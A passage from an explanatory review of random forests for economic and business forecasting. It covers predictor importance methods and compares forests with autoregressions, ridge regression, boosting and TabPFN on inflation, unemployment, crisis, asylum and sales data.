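2. Find every cut point that a tree uses for those predictors, and use the cut points to divide the data into cells.
3. Shuffle the predictor of interest within each cell and measure the rise in out-of-bag error.
4. Repeat for every tree and average the results.

In their simulation, this brought the scores much closer to the true pattern, although correlated predictors with small or zero coefficients still scored too high. A small panel can have too few rows for this method. A tree grown on the retail data leaves out about 88 rows. Three cut points on each of three other lags create 64 cells, so many rows may have few others to swap values with, and a row alone in its cell keeps its original value. Strobl and colleagues did not find small cells to be a serious problem, but their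 rows were independent.

Conditional shuffling measures what a predictor adds once the forest has the others, so two identical predictors would both score zero. This is useful for deciding whether to buy one more data series, but not for judging how much the forest uses the information in the series it already has.

### Refitting without a predictor

The most direct way to test whether a forest needs a predictor is to grow another forest without it and compare their errors on the same test quarters. Unlike shuffling the predictor after training, this doesn't create rows with impossible combinations of values. In hourly bike rental data, temperature ranked high on ordinary permutation importance, but Hooker and Mentch found that it mattered little when they shuffled it before growing a new forest.

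Refitting takes at least one extra forest per predictor, which is manageable with 240 rows but slow with thousands of predictors. Bénard and colleagues developed a faster method that keeps the original trees but ignores their splits on the predictor being assessed and recalculates the group averages. They proved that it converges to the correct importance when rows are independent, so the proof does not cover a panel with common shocks.

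Pure noise predictors can make a forest more accurate, so a larger error after dropping a column does not prove that the column contained useful information. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, added columns of random noise to data with 500 training rows and five useful predictors, then tested whether dropping the noise columns significantly increased the error of bagged trees. With many noise columns and a low signal-to-noise ratio, the test gave a false alarm nearly 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

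Replacing the columns with new random ones, instead of dropping them, brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%. Both forests then have the same number of columns, so any benefit from extra randomness applies to both. The retailer can do this by shuffling all of a series' lags together before training. The retailer still has only 12 test quarters, so a small difference in error could easily be due to chance.

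### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit among predictors that contain the same information. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For forecasting, let v(S) be the share of variance that the best forecast can explain using only the predictors in set S. With p predictors, the Shapley value of predictor j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \text{ without } j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \text{ and } j) - v(S)\bigr]$$

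The Shapley value of predictor j is the average increase in explained variance from adding j, taken over every order in which the predictors could enter the model. If two identical lags together explain 40% of the variance, the first to enter adds 40 percentage points and the second adds nothing. Each enters first in half of the orders, so each gets 20 points. The values of all predictors add up to the total share of variance explained.

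Bénard and colleagues recommend Shapley values for ranking every predictor that matters, and measures based on refitting for finding a small set that forecasts well. If two lags are identical, Shapley values divide the credit equally between them, while a set chosen by refitting needs only one. Shapley values also give credit to a lag that is useful only because it resembles another, so they cannot show which lag drives the outcome.

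The number of possible sets of predictors doubles with each added predictor. Four lags have 16 sets, but 20 predictors have more than a million, and each set could require its own forest. Most software instead calculates SHAP values, which apply the same idea to individual predictions and use shortcuts to avoid refitting. For trees, a popular shortcut sends a row down both sides of any split on a predictor outside the set and weights the two results by how many training rows went each way. Bénard and colleagues note that these weights are correct only if the predictors are independent, which lags are not.

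SHAP calculations can also use impossible combinations of feature values. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues examined a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, and their regression predicted 6.0. The SHAP value for its property tax rate was 448, because the calculation included predictions such as a price of −1,000. A forest would not make predictions that extreme, but its SHAP values can still depend on combinations absent from its training data.

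### Rankings that change over time

Importance scores vary with the random seed, so in 2007 Strobl and colleagues advised repeating the calculation with several seeds before interpreting the scores. If the ranking changes from seed to seed, the forest may need more trees. A stable ranking across seeds shows only that the calculation is precise for one data set, and the ranking could still differ in another period.

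The forecaster can check whether importance rankings are stable by recalculating them for each training window. Rankings from neighbouring windows will look similar partly because the windows share most of their data. In the retail panel's expanding-window test, the last window has 228 rows, and 216 of them were also in the one before. Comparing rankings from the first ten quarters of outcomes with those from the last ten is a stricter check, but each half has only 120 rows, so some changes in rank will be due to noise.

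Goulet Coulombe reports a striking change in his May 2026 paper on LGB+. The model is a boosted hybrid of trees and linear regressions, not a random forest. He shuffled each series together with all of its lags and moving averages and measured the percentage rise in mean squared error:

$$\text{importance}_g = 100 \times \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{original}}}$$

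where g is the group of columns that come from one series. In forecasts of US housing starts one quarter ahead, building permits were by far the most important predictor from 2007 to 2019. Builders normally get a permit before they start work, and the model used this mainly through its linear part. From 2021 to early 2025, the importance of permits was negative, which means that the forecasts became more accurate when he shuffled them. The most useful predictors were now the ratio of inventories to sales and a measure of job vacancies relative to unemployment, both of which worked through the trees.

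Other rankings changed less. For unemployment one quarter ahead, past unemployment and new claims for unemployment benefits were among the leading predictors in both periods. For industrial production, its own past values ranked first before the pandemic and banks' willingness to lend ranked first afterwards. Permits may not have permanently lost their value for forecasting housing, because the later period covers only 17 quarters, with unusual supply problems and a rapid rise in interest rates. Still, they ranked first for more than a decade and then made forecasts worse, and a retailer with 20 quarters of data would have little chance of anticipating such a change from importance scores.

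## Results on inflation, output and unemployment

Economists became interested in random forests largely because of one study of US inflation. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Madeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019) found that a random forest predicted inflation better than simple methods that economists had struggled to beat for years. The 2021 journal version uses the usual spelling of the first author's name, Medeiros.

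### US inflation from 1990 to 2015

The data were monthly and ran from January 1960 to December 2015. The predictors were 122 economic series and four common factors, which are weighted averages that summarise how the series move together. Four lags of each, plus four lags of inflation, made 508 columns. The forecasts covered 312 months from January 1990. They predicted inflation one to 12 months ahead and total inflation over the next three, six and 12 months.

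Each forecast used a rolling window of about 350 rows in the 1990s and about 480 after that, so there were always more predictors than rows. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution, but a forest can still work because each split uses only one predictor. The forest had 500 trees and the default mtry of one third of the predictors, so each split chose from about 169 of them.

The study compared the forest with three benchmarks: a random walk, which repeats the latest inflation rate; an autoregression, which uses only past inflation; and an unobserved-components model, which separates a slow-moving trend from temporary noise. The forest had a lower RMSE than all three at every horizon, and its average RMSE was almost 30% below the random walk's. The paper's introduction instead reports a gain of up to 30% in mean squared error, which would be only about 16% in RMSE.

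A random walk is an easy benchmark to beat for monthly inflation in this period. If inflation varied independently around a fixed average, the random walk's error variance would be twice that of a forecast that always predicted the average. The constant forecast's RMSE would be 1/√2, or 0.71, of the random walk's, which is 29% lower. Actual inflation had some persistence, which helps the random walk. Still, the forest's lead over the autoregression is better evidence of its accuracy, and Medeiros and colleagues found that this lead was statistically significant.

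Ridge regression, a linear method, came close to the forest in accuracy. The study used a procedure that discards models until the remaining ones are statistically hard to tell apart. Only ridge regression, the forest and two hybrids of forests and linear methods remained at every horizon. In the 1990s, penalised linear regressions were slightly better than the forest at short horizons. The forest did best from 2001 to 2015, when monthly inflation was almost twice as volatile.

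### Why the forest did well

A forest can beat a linear model because it picks better predictors or because it captures nonlinear relationships. Madeiros and colleagues built two hybrids to separate these explanations:

1. The first grew a small tree on each bootstrap sample, ran a linear regression on the predictors that the tree had used, and averaged the regressions' forecasts. It kept the trees' choice of predictors but removed the nonlinearity.
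2. The second used a version of the lasso to choose the predictors, then trained a forest on them. It kept the nonlinearity but replaced the forest's own selection.

Both hybrids beat the full forest one month ahead, but the forest was better at longer horizons. Medeiros and colleagues concluded that variable selection and nonlinearity both mattered. They suggested that inflation may respond differently to employment when the economy has spare capacity, and that firms and households may react less to interest rates when they are uncertain.

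The results for different economic conditions loosely fit this explanation. The forest's advantage was larger in recessions, but just 34 of the 312 months were in recessions and the differences were not significant. Its advantage over the benchmarks was significant in months of high economic uncertainty.

Other nonlinear methods could capture some of the same patterns. The forest had the lowest RMSE in 11 of 15 cases when compared with boosted trees, a neural network, and regressions with squared terms and interactions, though one of the regressions tied with it in five of those 11.

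The findings mostly held with data as first published. In a test covering 2001 to 2015, the forest gave the best forecasts of total inflation over three, six and 12 months, and ridge regression was best one month ahead.

### Mixed results elsewhere

In an earlier study, published in 2017, Garcia and colleagues compared many methods of forecasting Brazilian inflation, using the data available at the time of each forecast. Complete subset regression did best, rather than forests. It averages the forecasts of many small linear regressions, each with a different handful of predictors. The Brazilian data also included daily surveys of expected inflation, which the US study lacked. A forest may add less when good survey forecasts are available.

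*How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanović and Surprenant, 2022) is a broader comparison that varies one feature of the models at a time on five monthly US series. Nonlinearity, introduced through forests and kernel ridge regression, brought the largest gains, mostly in periods of financial stress or high uncertainty. Common factors were still the best way to condense many predictors. In the inflation study, by contrast, models based on factors did poorly, and neither the forest nor ridge regression relied much on factors. The best way to handle hundreds of predictors therefore seems to depend on the series being forecast.

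Relationships that change over time are a further difficulty, because a standard forest gives a row from 1975 the same chance of entering a tree as a row from last year. *Adaptive Trees*, a 2020 OECD working paper by Nicolas Woloszko, presents a method that gives recent observations more weight when it detects that the economy has changed. In tests on GDP growth in six large economies, three to 12 months ahead, the method generally forecast better than a random forest, standard boosted trees and a simple autoregression, and about as well as the OECD's existing model.

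### Six US series before and after the pandemic

The pandemic and the inflation that followed were a hard test of these methods. Goulet Coulombe compared a standard forest with many alternatives in the paper that introduced LGB+, the boosted hybrid of trees and linear regressions. The comparison covers six quarterly US series at horizons of one, two and four quarters.

The predictors came from a public database of US quarterly series. Each entered with four lags and with averages over two, four and eight quarters, and the models also included four common factors. Series that are published late entered with a one-quarter delay. The training data began in 1961. The models made direct forecasts and were refitted every two years on an expanding window. The forest had 500 trees, each trained on 75% of the rows, with a minimum node size of 5. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags.

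The first test period covered 51 quarters, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The second ended in early 2025 and covered 13 quarters for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, starting in 2022, and 17 quarters for the other three series, starting in 2021. The table shows the forest's relative RMSE, where a value below 1 means the forest was more accurate.

| Series | 2007–2019: 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | After the pandemic: 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
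|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| GDP growth | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Inflation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Term spread | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The term spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on US government debt.

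Before the pandemic, the forest beat the autoregression in 12 of 18 cases and was never more than 3% worse. The inflation results support the earlier study, using data at a different frequency and from partly different years. But most of the gains were small. For GDP, unemployment, inflation and housing starts, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was above 2 in only two of 12 comparisons, both for unemployment.

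After the pandemic, the forest won in only 5 of 18 cases. It did worse than the autoregression on inflation at all three horizons. The training data included the 1970s, when US inflation was higher than in 2022, so the forest's inability to forecast beyond its training range is unlikely to be the reason.

Unemployment forecasts deteriorated the most. Their relative RMSE rose from 0.86 to 1.43 one quarter ahead and reached 1.89 two quarters ahead. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, many indicators looked as they had before earlier recessions, and boosted trees forecast a large rise in unemployment that did not happen. A forest averages what happened after similar conditions in the past, so it is prone to the same mistake.

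### How much the second period can show

Goulet Coulombe warns that the autoregression failed on unemployment and industrial production after the pandemic. For those two series, relative RMSE ranks the models but does not show whether any of them forecast well. The paper attributes this to a small denominator, but a failing benchmark has large errors and therefore a large denominator, which makes every other model look better. A forest with a relative RMSE of 1.43 did even worse than the autoregression.

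The forest's best result after the pandemic was for GDP growth four quarters ahead, where its RMSE was 35% below the benchmark autoregression's. Its mean absolute error was only 6% lower, so most of the RMSE gain must have come from a few quarters in which the autoregression was far off. The Diebold–Mariano statistic was only 0.83.

The forest's losses are uncertain too. Even its RMSE of 1.89 for unemployment had a statistic of only −1.15. Across the four series above, the only statistic larger than 2 in absolute value was −2.84, for inflation four quarters ahead. The second period covers only 13 or 17 quarters from one unusual episode, which is too short to show that forests have permanently become worse. It does show that they can forecast poorly after a good record over 51 quarters.

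### Boosting, ridge regression and professional forecasters

The next table compares the forest with other methods from the same exercise. The first two columns of results show how many cases each method beat the autoregression in. The other columns give relative RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead and inflation two quarters ahead. The counts for plain ridge regression and professional forecasters leave out the term spread, so they cover 15 cases instead of 18.

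| Method | Wins, 2007–2019 | Wins, after | Unemployment, 2007–2019 | Unemployment, after | Inflation, 2007–2019 | Inflation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| LightGBM | 6 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| LGB+ | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Kernel ridge | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
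| TabPFN | 10 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Plain ridge | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Professional forecasters | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 1.29 |

The forest had a lower RMSE than LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program, in 11 of 18 cases before the pandemic, with three ties, and in 16 of 18 afterwards. LightGBM's relative RMSE reached 2.91 for unemployment forecasts two quarters ahead. These results give little support for treating boosting as the natural upgrade from a forest, as some forecasters do.

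LGB+ forecast unemployment much better than the forest did before the pandemic. It relied heavily on new claims for unemployment benefits. People file claims shortly before they appear in the unemployment figures, so the relationship between claims and unemployment is nearly mechanical and close to linear, which suits LGB+ better than a forest. After the pandemic, LGB+ also forecast unemployment worse than the autoregression did.

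Plain ridge regression was steadier than the forest. On the 15 cases without the term spread, the forest had a lower RMSE than ridge in nine cases before the pandemic but only four afterwards. Ridge did badly on inflation in the second period, but its relative RMSE for unemployment was 1.14, 1.02 and 0.59 at the three horizons, compared with 1.43, 1.89 and 1.45 for the forest.

Kernel ridge regression makes ridge regression nonlinear by comparing each new quarter with every past quarter. It was the most accurate method for inflation after the pandemic but one of the worst for unemployment. Choosing one method for every series based on its inflation results would therefore have led to serious errors in the unemployment forecasts.

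The professional forecasts are medians from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. All the other forecasts in the comparison predicted a recession that did not happen. The professional forecasts had a relative RMSE of 0.49 for unemployment four quarters ahead. They did worse on other series, with a relative RMSE of 1.59 for inflation one quarter ahead and 1.20 for GDP growth. The forest did better on GDP at all three horizons after the pandemic.

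### From a single number to a range

A central bank or a retailer often needs to know how far a forecast could miss. Forests can provide a range with little extra work, because the weights behind a forecast also describe a whole distribution of possible outcomes. The estimated probability that the outcome will be at most y is the total weight on past outcomes of y or less:

$$\hat F(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le y\}$$

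The last term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with three trees, the weights were 3/18 on an outcome of 40, 11/18 on 50, and 2/18 each on 60 and 70. The probability is therefore 17% for an outcome of at most 40, 78% for at most 50, 89% for at most 60 and 100% for at most 70.

A quantile is the lowest value at which this probability reaches a chosen level. Here the forecaster would report the median, 50, and an 80% range from the 10% quantile, 40, to the 90% quantile, 70. A quantile regression forest, which Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, gets its ranges from an ordinary forest in this way.

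Ordinary trees choose splits that separate average outcomes, so they can miss a predictor that affects only the uncertainty. Suppose one group has outcomes of 9 and 11 and another has outcomes of 0 and 20. Both average 10, so separating them does not reduce squared error, even though the second group's outcomes are far more uncertain.

A distributional forest, which Cevid and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses splits that make the whole distributions differ. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, give its usual splitting measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For outcomes u on one side of a split and v on the other, it is

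$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\psi(u,u')} + \overline{\psi(v,v')} - 2\,\overline{\psi(u,v)}$$

where ψ measures how similar two outcomes are and the bars denote averages over all pairs. The measure is large when outcomes resemble others on their own side more than those on the other side. With a bell-shaped ψ that has a width of 5, the two groups in the example score 1.18. Two identical groups would score zero.

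The forest's forecast range cannot extend beyond the outcomes in its training data, whichever splits it uses. If the data cover only 20 quarters, they may not include a severe downturn, and the lower end of the range will then be too high.

### A distributional forest against ARIMA

Grob and colleagues tested a distributional forest on annual inflation, the change in consumer prices over the previous 12 months, in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The test periods began in 1986 for the United States, 2010 for the euro area and 2000 for Switzerland, and all ended in April 2025. The forest used about 20 economic series for each economy and the latest 12 inflation rates. They compared it mainly with an ARIMA model that predicts the next change in inflation from the latest one. Both models were retrained every month on an expanding window of data.

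Besides RMSE, the study reports the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole forecast distribution. It is lower when the distribution is narrow and close to the outcome. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

| Months ahead | US RMSE, ARIMA | US RMSE, forest | US CRPS, ARIMA | US CRPS, forest | Swiss RMSE, ARIMA | Swiss RMSE, forest |
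|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1.87 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

ARIMA was better one and three months ahead, and the forest was better at six and 12. This is partly because next month's annual inflation rate shares 11 of its 12 monthly price changes with the current rate, which gives a large advantage to a model that starts from the current rate. The annual rate a year from now has no monthly changes in common with the current one. Grob and colleagues attribute the forest's long-range accuracy to the longer inflation history it uses.

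In the euro area, the forest's RMSE was 1.30 one month ahead, nearly four times ARIMA's 0.33. Three months ahead, it was 1.49, compared with ARIMA's 0.76. The euro-area data began only in 2001, and inflation had never gone much above 4% before it passed 10% in 2022. The forest could not forecast such rates until they had entered its training data. One month ahead, about 6% of outcomes fell outside the forest's entire predicted distribution. Training the forest on changes in inflation, which ARIMA uses, might have prevented much of this.

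The gains at 12 months may be overstated. In the paper's formula, the forest's forecast at month t is a weighted average of the outcomes h months after each month up to and including t. At a horizon of 12, that would include inflation rates not yet known at month t, among them the one being forecast. This may only be a slip in the notation, but if the program followed the formula, the number of unknown outcomes in training would grow with the horizon, and the forest would look better at longer horizons than it should.

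Grob and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They used a running measure of evidence against calibration, which should rarely become large if the forecasts are calibrated, and treated a value of around 100 as clear evidence that they are not. For US forecasts one month ahead, the measure reached about 5 × 10¹⁴ for the forest, because its forecast ranges were too wide, and about 18,000 for ARIMA. At longer horizons, it gave no clear evidence that the forest was miscalibrated.

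The forest also passed this test at 12 months in the euro area, where ARIMA clearly failed. The forest's pass is weak evidence in its favor, because the test split about 164 overlapping forecasts into 12 sequences of only about 14 each.

### Foundation models and other replacements

In Goulet Coulombe's 2026 comparison, the random forest is a benchmark for newer methods, including TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a wide range of data so that others can use it without retraining it. TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial data sets. To make a forecast, it takes the training rows and the new row together and returns a prediction in a single step, so the forecaster doesn't grow trees or fit coefficients.

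Before the pandemic, TabPFN and the forest were about equally accurate. TabPFN had the lower RMSE in eight of 18 cases, including unemployment at all three horizons. After the pandemic, it had the lower RMSE in 13 of 18 cases, and it was the only method in the comparison to beat the autoregression on unemployment one quarter ahead in that period. But on industrial production, its relative RMSE was between 1.32 and 1.85, and the forest did better at every horizon.

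Time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, take a sequence of past values as input instead of a table. Their training data include many real series. If those series cover the test years, the model may have been trained on the outcomes it is asked to forecast, or on other outcomes that moved with them, and an expanding-window test would not remove that leakage. TabPFN largely avoids this problem because its training data were artificial.

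For inflation, Goulet Coulombe also included a neural network with separate parts for expected inflation, spare capacity and commodity prices. The network beat the autoregression at all three horizons before the pandemic, with relative RMSEs between 0.84 and 0.89. Afterwards, it was slightly better than the autoregression one and two quarters ahead but 24% worse four quarters ahead. In 2025, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger of the Bank of England also used economic theory in a boosted-tree model of inflation, which updates one group of related predictors at a time. This makes it easier to see which part of the economy drives a forecast.

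## Results on country panels, company data and short business series

Panels of countries or products usually have many units with less history for each than the long single-country record used in US macroeconomic forecasting, which makes them closer to the retailer's data. Random forests have done well on some of these panels and badly on others, and some of the most impressive results come from tests that do not measure forecasting.

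### Warning of financial crises

A central bank that expects a financial crisis can make banks hold more capital before it starts. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) compares forests with logistic regression, the usual method, to see which gives better warnings of a crisis. This is a classification task, since the outcome is yes or no.

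Bluwstein and colleagues used data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. The outcome is "yes" in each of the two years before a crisis. They dropped the crisis years and the four years after each one, because a recovering economy looks different from a healthy one. They also dropped the world wars, most of the 1930s and rows with missing figures. That left 1,249 rows, 95 of them "yes" years before 49 crises. The 12 predictors included each country's credit growth and the slope of its yield curve (long-term minus short-term interest rates), plus the average of each across the other countries.

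The table gives each method's AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random pre-crisis year above a random ordinary one.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 |
| Neural network | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 |
| Single tree | 0.759 |

Extremely randomised trees are a variant of the random forest. Each tree trains on all the rows. At each split, it draws one random cut point for each candidate predictor and keeps the best of those cuts.

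The gap between 0.870 and 0.822 makes a practical difference. When both methods catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, extremely randomised trees give false alarms in 18% of ordinary years and logistic regression in 31%. With 95 pre-crisis years and 1,154 ordinary ones, each method gives 76 correct alarms, but the trees give about 208 false ones and the regression about 358. Even with the trees, only about one alarm in four comes before a crisis.

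Trees can also represent thresholds. Bluwstein and colleagues found that credit growth was mostly harmless below about 3% a year, but the risk of a crisis rose sharply above that. A logistic regression misses this kind of threshold unless the forecaster adds a term for it.

These scores do not measure forecasting, because the main test assigned rows to training and test sets at random. Bluwstein and colleagues acknowledge that the models therefore used data from later crises to predict earlier ones. They chose this design because there are too few crises for a forecasting test to distinguish the models reliably. They kept the two years before each crisis in the same set, so that the models could not use one year to predict the other.

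The random split may still favour flexible methods, because trees can use the two international averages to find other countries' rows from the same year and learn whether crises followed there. A logistic regression has only one coefficient per predictor, so it is much less able to pick out a single year.

Bluwstein and colleagues also report that most of the machine learning methods still beat logistic regression in a test that used only past data. But they cite a 2018 study by Beutel and colleagues in which logistic regression consistently did better than machine learning on quarterly data from after 1970. Records that start in 1970 leave out a century of earlier crises, which may explain part of the disagreement. This also suggests that a forest's advantage may depend on having many crises to learn from.

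### Forecasting asylum applications

Forecasting how many asylum seekers governments need to prepare for is a regression task. *Forecasting Bilateral Refugee Flows with High-dimensional Data and Machine Learning Techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2023) predicts monthly asylum applications from 150 countries of origin to the 27 EU members, using data from January 2008 to April 2021. Each unit in the panel is a corridor, such as Afghanistan to Germany. The predictors include almost 200 series on Google searches for terms such as "visa" and several hundred indicators of economic conditions, conflict and disasters.

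Each corridor had its own random forest and gradient boosting model, both trained on the previous 50 months, and the forecast was the average of the two. The benchmark was a random walk, which repeats the latest monthly count at every horizon.

One month ahead, the random walk was more accurate on average than the combined forecast across the 500 largest corridors. In the 20 largest, the combined forecast was more accurate only from six months ahead. Across the 1,000 largest, the combined forecast was more accurate on average even at one month, which Boss and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller corridors having fewer sudden surges. *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2025), a later version with 157 countries of origin, reports that the combination beat the random walk at horizons between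 3 and 12 months.

Boss and colleagues calculate a relative RMSE for each corridor and then average the ratios. These averages need careful interpretation because a few bad corridors can outweigh an equal number of equally good ones. If a method halves the error in one corridor and doubles it in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 and their average is 1.25.

Predicting the number of applications directly may have made the short-range forecasts harder than necessary, because a forest could not forecast a count above the highest in its 50-month window. In 2015, applications to the EU rose by nearly 130% to more than 1.2 million. Most versions also left out past applications, the only data the random walk uses, because those figures arrive late. Adding them made little difference. Predicting the change from the latest available count might help more, since a forest that forecast no change would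 then match the random walk.

The range limit was useful in other corridors. Boss and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which combines the penalties of ridge regression and the lasso, and a regression on common factors. Both linear methods sometimes produced errors that were "nearly infinitely large". The study treated applications as Poisson counts, and such models usually exponentiate a linear prediction, which can turn a moderate overshoot into an enormous one. A forest cannot fail in this way, so it is safer when software forecasts hundreds of corridors and nobody checks each forecast.

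The search data added little to the other predictors. In the 20 largest corridors, though, a model that used only search data did about as well as the others six months ahead and slightly better 12 months ahead. Google publishes search data within a day, while many official statistics take months, so the search-only model may be more useful.

Fifty months is very little data for hundreds of predictors, and pooling the corridors would provide far more rows. Pick and Timmermann cite a 2006 study of international migration in which regressions with shared slopes and a separate level for each unit gave better forecasts than fully pooled or separate regressions. The closest equivalent for a forest would be to train it on all the corridors after subtracting each corridor's average.

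### A close fit to investment data

A forest's R² can be misleadingly high when nobody has tested its forecasts. *GDP-GFCF Dynamics Across Global Economies* uses about 400 annual observations on 32 countries from 2000 to 2022. It relates investment as a share of GDP to the previous year's growth, unemployment, taxes and inflation. For members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the forest had an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.10 for a panel regression.

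The study describes no split between training and test years, so these figures cannot support a forecasting claim. A forest of fully grown trees can reach about 0.86 on its training data when the outcomes are pure noise. If 0.884 is the training fit of such a forest, the earlier formula gives an out-of-bag R² of

$$1-\frac{1-0.884}{0.135}\approx 0.14$$

This is only slightly above the regression's 0.10, and it would still benefit from the leakage that affects out-of-bag error in panels.

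Adding the previous year's investment as a predictor raised the forest's R² to 0.97. The study compares this with the 0.10 from the regression, which did not include past investment. In a regression that did include it, past investment had a coefficient of 0.99, meaning that each country's investment share stays close to its previous value. A forecast that repeated last year's share would therefore be a much tougher benchmark.

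The study uses the forest mainly to rank the predictors, which does not require a forecasting test.

### How much history a forest needs

Many businesses have no panel, only one short series for each product. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues compared classical and machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, most with between 81 and 126 observations. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, report that the classical methods performed better, with exponential smoothing ranking first. The machine learning methods included single trees but no forest, so the result is little evidence of how well forests would perform.

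Cerqueira and colleagues followed this up by comparing methods, including a random forest, on training series of different lengths. The machine learning methods improved relative to the classical ones as the series got longer, and the team concluded that the classical methods were better only on very short series.

Random forests did not catch up in Steinmeister and Pauly's own tests. They used monthly sales in 110 categories of semiconductor products, with 92 to 392 months of data per category, and fitted a separate model to each category. They tested the models from January 2018 to August 2023, training only on past data. They also tuned mtry and the minimum node size at every step, so poor default settings are unlikely to explain the result.

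The next table shows the forest's errors divided by those of exponential smoothing with trend and seasonal terms. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, measures each error as a share of actual sales. The forecasts are for quarterly sales, made once the first month's figure is known.

| Length of history | Categories | Average months | Mean absolute error, forest ÷ smoothing | MAPE, forest ÷ smoothing |
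|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29 | 222 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Medium | 31 | 324 | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Long | 50 | 392 | 1.44 | 1.21 |

The forest did worse in all three groups, even with 392 months of data. The groups differed in breadth as well as length, because the broadest categories tend to have the longest histories.

Growth in sales is a more likely explanation for the semiconductor results than a shortage of data. Semiconductor sales rose from 0.22% of world GDP in 1990 to 0.61% in 2022. Steinmeister and Pauly applied a Box–Cox transformation, which compresses large values but keeps them in the same order, so a forest trained on the transformed sales still cannot forecast sales above the highest value in its training data. The paper describes no differencing for the machine learning methods. In the M4 tests described earlier, a forest with a trend adjustment beat exponential smoothing on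 annual series. The semiconductor results are therefore stronger evidence against training a forest on sales levels than against forests in general.

### Human experts and one more month of data

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the organisation that collects these figures, gathers forecasts from industry experts every May and November. The experts know about their own companies' orders and contracts, while the models used only past sales in the category being forecast.

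The experts meet about halfway through the quarter they are forecasting, and the organisation publishes the first month's sales together with their forecasts. Steinmeister and Pauly therefore tested each model with and without that month's sales. In this table, values below 1 mean the model beat the experts.

| Method | MAPE, first month unknown | MAPE, first month known | Mean absolute error, first month unknown | Mean absolute error, first month known |
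|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.14 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 1.09 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Median of all eight models | 1.14 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

The experts beat every model when the models lacked the first month. Adding that month let the classical models beat the experts easily, and the forest matched them on mean absolute error. The extra month mattered more than the choice of method, since a forest with it made smaller errors than any classical model without it.

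If errors in different months are unrelated, knowing one of the three months should cut the mean squared error by about a third. It fell by half for the random forest and by 58% for seasonal ARIMA, probably because knowing the latest month also improves the forecasts for the other two.

The second comparison is not quite fair to the experts, who probably knew their own companies' sales for the first month but did not yet have the industry total that the models received. The test also includes only 11 rounds of expert forecasts, and some of the 110 categories are totals of others, so a single unusual quarter could affect many of the comparisons at once.

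### Retail demand and the M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 is the best-known test of tree methods on retail demand. Competitors forecast daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, for a total of about 30,000 series of up to 1,941 days each. Most of the leading entries used LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, and trained each model on many series at once.

The M5 organisers included random forests among their benchmarks, but the best benchmark was exponential smoothing fitted to each product in each store, with the forecasts then added up. M5 therefore supports carefully built boosted models rather than tree methods in general.

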